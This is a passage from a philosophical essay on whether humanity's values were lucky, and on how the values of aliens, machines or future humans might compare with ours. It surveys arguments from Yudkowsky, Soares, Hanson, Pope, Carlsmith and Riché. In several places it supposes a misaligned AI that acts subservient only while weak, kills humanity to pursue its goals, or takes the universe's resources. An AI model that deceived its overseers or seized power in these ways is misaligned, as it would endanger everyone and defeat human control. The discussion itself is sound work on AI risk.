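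The objection works against a designer who might have wanted something else. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one intelligent species in a thousand has human-like values when nobody guides evolution, and that one possible designer in a thousand would want such values. Adding a designer, even one who always succeeds, leaves the probability at one in a thousand. A reader of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* suggested that we may live in a simulation whose makers belong to a world where minds are fundamental. Another reader replied that this moves the question from a place where we can explain the answer to one where we can't.

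Theists usually believe in a designer who did not evolve and could not have been anything but good, so God's preferences could not have been different. Anyone who says that every designer must have evolved is assuming that this view is false. The theist's explanation works if a necessarily good being exists, but somebody who doubts that such a being exists will find the explanation at least as doubtful.

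Does God want us to love one another because love is good, or is love good because God wants it? Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a version of this question about piety. If love is good because God wants it, then God's attitudes set the standard, and the reasoning about loops in Yudkowsky's dialogue applies to God instead of to us. Many theists avoid this by saying that God's nature, rather than God's will, is the standard of goodness. If God wants love because it is good, then there is an independent moral truth that God knows and arranged evolution to reflect.

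Theists must also explain the values we reject. Hatred of outsiders is common, and selection can explain it, but a good designer would presumably not want people to have it. Theists may reply that God let evolution or human freedom run its course. But the more they attribute to an unguided process, the less the designer explains why our other values are good.

### What each side can say about luck

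We can ask separately whether the outcome was unlikely, surprising or lucky, and metaethics mainly affects the last two questions. The table separates realists who think evolution had no connection with moral truth from those who think it had one, through tracking, a third factor or God.

| Description | Realist who sees no connection | Realist who sees a connection | Anti-realist |
|---|---|---|---|
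| "Unlikely" | Depends on biology and on how detailed the description of our values is | The same, but tracking or a designer would make true moral beliefs more likely | Depends on biology and on how detailed the description is |
| "Surprising" | Yes, if our values match moral truth, since nothing explains the match | No, if the connection is real | No, since our attitudes help to make the standard |
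| "Lucky" | Yes, if we reached the truth by a fluke | Perhaps, if we could easily have evolved without the connection | Yes by human standards, if our values were unlikely, but not by a standard independent of all creatures |

A realist who sees no connection could also conclude that our values probably don't match the moral truth, in which case there would be no coincidence to explain. Moral truth would still be a target set before humans evolved, as the earlier calculation required, but we would know only that our beliefs seem true to us, not that we had hit the target.

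The anti-realist can consistently call an unlikely outcome lucky and say that it needs no special explanation. People say this sort of thing about their own lives. Suppose a woman's parents met because her father missed a train. She is glad to exist, and her existence was unlikely, so she can reasonably call the missed train lucky without suspecting that someone delayed her father on purpose. Her gladness isn't a mistake just because the event she is judging also produced her.

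The same reasoning works for values. Suppose that an intelligent species could evolve any one of a thousand sets of values, that all are equally likely, and that the species would call its own values good whichever set it got. The chance of getting our set is one in a thousand, but the species is certain to get a set it calls good. If most of the other sets are worse by our standards, then we were lucky by those standards. This luck isn't surprising, because one of the sets had to come up and, for an anti-realist, there was no independent moral truth for the result to match.

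If biologists discovered that building a civilisation favours values like ours, the anti-realist would have to accept that the outcome was more likely, and therefore less lucky, than she had thought, but she could keep her view of what makes it good.

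## What does the answer imply about minds that come after us or instead of us?

Hanson also asked Yudkowsky why, if the universe did not need extraordinary luck to produce values that we think good, such values would be unlikely in the stage after ours. The minds in that stage could be machines, descendants of ours who have changed, or another species that uses the resources humanity would have used.

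### The standard now comes first

Yudkowsky's reply that human value is a miracle only by its own standard implies an answer, though he did not state it in the thread. Evolution produced our values together with the standard by which we judge them. A reflective species would probably have approved of most of its values, whatever values evolution had given it. But our standard will exist before the next mind does, so that mind's values can fail to meet it.

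Suppose again that there are a thousand possible sets of values, all equally likely, and that every species approves only of its own. The first species to look back was certain to approve of its values, whichever set it got. If a second mind gets its values from a separate draw, the chance that the first species will approve of them is one in a thousand. Any particular set was just as likely in the first draw as in the second, but the first draw also gave the first species the standard by which it judges both.

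So good values could have been improbable even though humans developed them, and that first success would need no explanation. A moral realist might still expect the next minds to have a better chance of developing good values, if intelligent minds tend to discover moral truths.

The second mind would normally approve of its own values too. A machine that wanted paperclips might look back on its origins and find them fortunate. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a critic who would be content with a galaxy of agents nothing like us, as long as they found "great value and interest" in their own goals. The critic assumes that these agents can take an interest in things, an ability that humans care about and a paperclip maximiser might lack.

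This shows only that a match isn't guaranteed, not that it is improbable. A child's values depend partly on her parents', and people who care about the future have a reason to pass their values on. The chance of a match therefore depends on how the new mind comes about and how much it inherits from us.

The 2009 comment that graded how likely aliens were to have certain values, apparently by Yudkowsky, did the same for a paperclip maximiser. Such a machine might arise from self-improving code, or people might build it without knowing what they were doing. The comment graded its chance of having something like pleasure and pain as medium, and its chances of having boredom and humour as low. If medium means 0.5 and low means 0.1, as before, and the values are independent, the machine has a 0.05 probability of having both boredom and something like pleasure and pain, compared with 0.45 for an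 evolved alien. The comment gave no reasons for the machine's grades.

### Machines, aliens and people

In 2022 Soares ranked four possible futures by how much value each would get from the part of the universe that humanity could in principle reach. He put people helped by a superintelligence that shared their ideals first, and people who never built a superintelligence second. A random alien species with a superintelligence that served its goals was third, and a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals are not what its makers would have wanted, was last. His "vague intuition" was that the value falls by a large factor at each step. He was more confident in ranking aliens above a misaligned superintelligence than in ranking unaided humans above aliens.

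He thought that if people never build a superintelligence, they have a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of their region of space, a 50 per cent chance of losing it to evolved aliens and a 30 per cent chance of losing it to a misaligned AI that aliens built. The table converts his odds into percentages and compares them with his odds for a world where no aliens or alien machines ever take over.

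| How the future turns out | Aliens or their machines may take over | Nobody else ever takes over |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the best possible | 3% | 14% |
| Worse than that, but at least as good as thriving human civilisations everywhere | 15% | 68% |
| Worse again, but with lives at least as good as a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much consciousness | 15% | 7% |
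| The same, with little or no consciousness | 42% | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |

A future in one of the top three rows has a probability of 85 per cent if nobody else takes over, and 39 per cent otherwise. If we assume that misaligned alien machines almost never produce such a future, these figures imply a chance, a, that evolved aliens would:

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × a = 0.39,

so a is about 0.44. Soares would probably not want anyone to lean on this. He called his numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and expected to find some of them inconsistent if he thought for longer. He gave them only because he thought they conveyed more than the word "likely".

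He ranked aliens above misaligned machines because their values would have come from a process more like the one that shaped ours. Natural selection favours aliens that leave descendants over many generations, as it favoured our ancestors, so they should want some of the same things we do. Developers, by contrast, select an AI for doing well at tasks that they hope require intelligence. He did not think they could remove this difference by putting AIs in a pen and rewarding them for multiplying, because this setup would differ from natural evolution in too many ways.

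Overlap can also make things worse. A species that cares about conscious experience could create a great deal of joy or suffering, while a machine indifferent to experience is less likely to create much of either. Soares guessed that overlap helps on balance, and that aliens whose ideal future would be worse than nothing are fairly rare.

Much of his ranking depends on consciousness. He put the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and he was about 90 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He argued that a process can steer the future without being conscious. His example was an imagined time machine that tries random actions and resets history until a chosen outcome occurs. It would get around obstacles without planning or feeling anything. Even so, he thought people might be glad to meet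 a species without consciousness if it had an interesting history and culture.

Someone could object that ranking other species by human standards is parochial. Soares answered that concern for all minds is itself a human value and doesn't require us to be indifferent to what other minds do. If one alien species were about to exterminate a gentler one, a person with this concern would want to protect the victims, whether or not either species cared about us.

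The ranking seems to give too little weight to one way machines could come to resemble us. Developers train many AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, which aliens have never read. Grace's comparison with learned faces therefore fits these systems much better than it fits aliens, and it suggests that their values might end up closer to ours than any alien's would, although a system can learn what people value without valuing it.

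### Would the same argument condemn our grandchildren?

Hanson thinks this kind of reasoning proves too much. In his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he summarised their case as two claims. The first is that we can't predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it, and that a powerful mind would kill us to get most of the things it might want. The second is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are so rare that no given process is likely to produce them.

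Neither part depends on the mind being a machine. Selection and culture will also change our biological descendants, who may greatly outnumber the people who stay as we are. Hanson says the same reasoning implies that these descendants will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker. He finds that conclusion absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt the argument about machines.

Some people had told him AI is different because it may change faster. He replied that culture also changes human values fairly quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures live through. Others had said that human desires are less pliable than a machine's, but he thought culture makes us quite pliable.

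Arithmetic supports his point about speed. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, and nothing lost returns, only about 37 per cent of the original values remain after 100 generations. A machine whose values changed by the same total amount in a week would end up no further from our values.

But human values may not drift in this way, because each generation inherits nearly the same genes for pain, hunger and attachment. Culture may therefore shift values around a fixed centre instead of steadily away from it. Attitudes to homosexuality changed in many countries within a lifetime, while approval of cooperation was nearly unanimous in the 60 societies Curry studied. This is roughly what we would expect if genes kept the basic values stable and culture shaped the details. A machine has no such inheritance, and our descendants could lose theirs if they redesigned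 their brains.

Speed may also matter because a slow change in values, whatever its size, gives people more chances to correct it. When values change over many generations, people who still hold something close to the old values can object at every step. If a machine's values change in a week, people may not notice until it is too late.

Even if Hanson's parallel is exact, it doesn't show that machines are safe. Someone could accept it and worry about biological descendants as well, especially if Hanson is right that they will eventually evolve to consciously aim at having more descendants.

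He also doubts three specific claims, one of which is that joy is rare. He thinks it is likely to be common but gives no argument for this. The evidence from animals doesn't settle the question, because a creature might have signals that work like pleasure and pain without feeling anything. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could feel joy, but only if its makers carefully gave it that ability.

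Another is that all human influence must come early. Hanson thinks there could be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the essay, supported this by quoting Maarten Boudry on dogs. Breeders made most dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced. Boudry thinks AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release, and companies try to eliminate dangerous behaviour.

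This is a reasonable account of why a product might become more agreeable, but it becomes less reassuring as AI systems take over more of the design and selection of their successors. Breeders can also see when a dog bites, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI may act subservient only while it is weak.

### Was the taste for ice cream predictable?

Hanson still doubts the claim that a mind's earlier selection or training gives no information about what it will later want. Falk Lieder, replying to the reposted essay, argued that people could have predicted the human taste for ice cream and sucralose. A creature with limited brainpower can't calculate how each action will affect its reproduction, so it needs detectors for useful intermediate goals, such as finding energy. These detectors check only a few features, and only as precisely as past conditions required. Something new with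 the right features will set off the detector even if it serves no purpose. Our ancestors gained nothing by telling sugar from sucralose, so the human tongue doesn't do it reliably.

Lieder concluded that developers should be able to predict similar failures in AI systems, and could then prevent them or reduce the harm. Regulators could also keep a system away from situations where it is likely to go wrong, much as governments ban highly addictive drugs that imitate the brain's own signals.

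Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases, but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess, comedy, monasteries or philosophy from natural selection under constraints. These activities have a more distant or complicated relationship to any detector, yet they are a large part of human life. He thought developers might be able to use Lieder's theory to predict that a system will probably misapply what it has learned, but not how it will do so.

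They may both be right, about different levels of detail. It is fairly easy to predict that a fruit-eating animal will like sweetness, but much harder to predict that it will build monasteries. Lieder also already knew that people like sucralose when he made his prediction. A better test would be to examine the diet and senses of a little-studied animal, then write down which artificial foods it will prefer before offering it any.

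Predicting the outline of a later mind's values may not be enough. A developer who knows that an AI will want something like approval from its users still doesn't know what that desire will become when the AI can create its own users. Training gives us some evidence about what an AI will value, but the part we can't predict may matter most.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to the values trained AI systems will have. Natural selection influences values only indirectly, through genes for a brain that then learns from its own rewards and experience, whereas training adjusts an AI's network directly. In this respect, Pope argues, training is more like learning within one person's lifetime than like the evolution of the species.

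He also thinks evolution could not have made people want to maximise inclusive fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them could want it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. If this is right, the fact that people don't want fitness is only weak evidence about whether a system that can form a concept of its trainers' intended goal would come to want that goal.

Rewards and values seem more simply related within a lifetime. Someone who grew up showing affection for dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks that giving that person far more power probably wouldn't change this. He doesn't claim that people simply want reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved, because they would judge the button by the values they had already learned.

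Pope initially gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, and human evolution about 4 per cent. He pointed out that billions of people have learned values, while the human species evolved only once. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Wei Dai asked how this account explains people such as Nick Bostrom, who cares about enormous numbers of possible future lives, since nobody gets repeated rewards during childhood for helping the distant future. Another participant replied that such goals became possible only after thousands of years of cultural change. Cultural change explains where the idea came from, but it explains less clearly why only some of the people who encounter the idea care about it.

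Another reader imagined a snake with human intelligence that grew up and went to school among people. Pope agreed that the snake would probably value very different things, because it would lack the human reward system. He explained that his 4 per cent measured how much evolution tells us about AI, not how much it contributed to human values.

That seems a fair clarification, but the snake shows a limit to the comparison with human learning. People learn broadly similar values partly because evolution gave them similar rewards, whereas a trained system gets its rewards from its developers. If its learning resembles ours, its values will probably be related to what the developers rewarded, which need not be what they meant to reward or what people care about. Pope's argument changes little for aliens, because natural selection would have built their reward systems, as it built ours.

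### Would people ruin the future for one another?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's parallel further in *An even deeper atheism*. If a future shaped by slightly different values would be nearly worthless, he asks, why would that be true only of machines' values, when people's values also differ slightly from each other?

The theoretical case for value fragility relies on a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a poor guide once somebody tries hard to maximise it. Two sets of values can lead to nearly the same choices in every situation people have met so far. But a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities, and at the extremes the two sets may lead to completely different choices.

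Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. They agree about a great deal in everyday life, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would also be content to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a convincing simulation, two futures that Yudkowsky considered worthless.

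Taken to its end, this reasoning implies that a person should trust nobody else with the future, not even her later self, who might read a book and change slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But anyone who applies the argument to machines and not to people needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that people would agree after enough reflection, but he considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

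In a later essay he separates two easily confused claims. One is that people who start with slightly different attitudes will still have different values after reflection. The other is that slightly different values lead to very different futures when someone pursues them with great power. If either is false, people may have little to fear from each other's ideals.

A toy example shows how much the form of the values matters. Ann and Ben care about two goods, x and y, and must divide a fixed stock of resources between the goods, so that x + y = 1. Ann gives x a weight of 0.6 and y a weight of 0.4. Ben's weights are reversed, except in the last row of the table, where he doesn't care about x at all. The table shows how good two futures are for Ann, compared with her ideal.

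| How worth depends on the goods | Ben decides everything | They split resources evenly between the goods |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each: 0.6x + 0.4y | 67% | 83% |
| With diminishing returns: 0.6√x + 0.4√y | 92% | 98% |
| As a product, x^0.6 × y^0.4, and Ben ignores x | 0% | 98% |

Ann loses little from Ben's different weights when each good has diminishing returns. She loses everything only when he ignores something she considers essential. An even split avoids half of the harm Ben would do in the first case and most of it in the other two. The example is too favorable in one respect, because it fixes the list of goods in advance. Carlsmith worries about possibilities that nobody has considered, where Ann and Ben might discover that they had meant different things by x.

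He notes that many people expect a future with several centres of power to be safer, but he has not found a strong argument for this if none of those in power shares one's own values. The even split helps Ann because her values are given some weight, but it would not help her if Ben and a third person divided everything and neither cared about x.

### What would human extinction lose?

If humanity died out, other minds might eventually use the resources that our descendants would have used. How much the long-run future would lose then depends partly on what those minds value. Let V(ours) be the average worth of the future if humanity survives, including the chance that it goes badly. Let V(others) be the worth of what others would do with the same resources, and let s be the share of those resources that they would use. The loss is

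V(ours) − s × V(others).

This leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which would be a catastrophe whatever happened to distant galaxies afterwards.

Maxime Riché thinks s is large, and the title of *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives his estimate. In the table, V(ours) is 1, and the bottom row uses his estimate.

| Share that others use | V(others) = −0.5 | V(others) = 0.1 | V(others) = 0.5 | V(others) = 1 |
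|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 84% | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

According to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, if humanity died out, aliens, another animal species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space, and any of them might do worse with it than our descendants would. If they did harm, the loss from our extinction would be greater than the whole value of our own future.

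*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* separates two hypotheses that together would make the loss from human extinction small. The first is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them, and the second is that they would use those resources about as well as we would. If both hold, people who care about the long-run future might do better to put less effort into preventing extinction and more into making AI share our values if humanity does spread into space.

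Riché's figure of 84 per cent depends on a choice of decision theory as well as a forecast of where aliens will go. He says it applies under evidential decision theory, in which you judge an act by what it would be evidence for, but not under causal decision theory, in which you count only what the act causes. His estimate needs only a weak version of the evidential theory, in which you count yourself as also deciding for any exact copies of you elsewhere in the universe.

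This makes a difference because copies of us should be more numerous in a universe where civilisations are common. Suppose that you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that the universe is crowded, but that a crowded universe would contain 1,000 times as many copies of you. If you weight each possibility by the number of copies, the crowded universe gets

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91,

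or 91 per cent of the weight. A crowded universe is also one where others would take most of what we left.

The self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities with more observers, has a similar effect. Without it, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model put 89 per cent of the probability on intelligence evolving about once or less in the observable universe. Even if others used everything in the remaining 11 per cent of cases, the average s would be about 0.11, and the loss from extinction would be at least 0.89 when V(others) is 1. The choice between 0.84 and 0.11 therefore depends more on disputed rules of reasoning than on astronomical observations. Soares takes a different view of distance, writing that if the nearest aliens were 500 million light-years away, our extinction would waste all the stellar fuel within that distance.

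In 2025, Riché argued that spacefaring civilisations would have similar values, partly because whoever shapes one has won a series of races in which the winner takes nearly everything. The competitors are first chemistries of life and kinds of planet, then species, regions, governments and companies, and finally the individuals who influence the first superintelligences. On Earth, he suggested, those individuals might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more widely spread. In his account, each race removes some variety, and similar pressures towards cooperation, trade and trust across civilisations would remove more. Civilisations that could not cooperate would often destroy themselves before they spread into space.

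He thought we should expect humanity's future to be about as valuable as that of other civilisations unless we have information that sets humanity apart. Because nobody can predict the far future well, he thought humans would have to be very unusual before we should expect anything else. He did not claim that aliens would share our exact values. He presented this argument as one side of the case and left the objections for elsewhere.

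Many of the traits selected by the races he describes, such as ambition, technical skill and willingness to cooperate, are mainly means to other ends. Two civilisations could both be run by ambitious engineers while one devoted its wealth to music and the other to duels. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect similar abilities and institutions than similar values.

The starting point also depends on what V measures. If it measures pleasure minus suffering, whoever feels them, there is no obvious reason to think humans are special. But if it measures how well a future fits human values, humanity is not a random draw from all civilisations, because the standard came from us. Our descendants would start from that standard, though they might abandon it, as Hanson's objection suggests. Soares judges futures by human values that include concern for all minds. He expected aliens to do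 so much worse than people that his V(others) would probably be 0.1 or lower.

Another reader told Riché that he could influence the direction of humanity's future but not that of aliens. If people are likely to use the time well, this is a reason to value survival more highly, because their efforts would raise V(ours). In an earlier discussion of alien colonization of Earth, a commenter found the evolutionary argument that aliens would create something of value "somewhat convincing" at first, but would not have been very surprised if it failed under scrutiny.

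The formula also treats the worth of the universe as a sum over separate regions. Soares thought that much of the value of aliens might come from meeting them, so a universe shared by two civilisations could be better than one occupied by either alone. If he is right, human extinction would also lose the value of that meeting, even if aliens used every star we left behind.

How much is lost also depends on what causes our extinction. If a pandemic killed everyone, our part of the universe would stay empty until somebody else arrived. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then spread into space, it would take the resources, leaving aliens little more than we would have left them. The loss would then be roughly V(ours) − V(AI), however many alien civilisations there were and however good their values. Riché likewise says that his hypotheses would reduce the value of preventing extinction but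 not of preventing misalignment.
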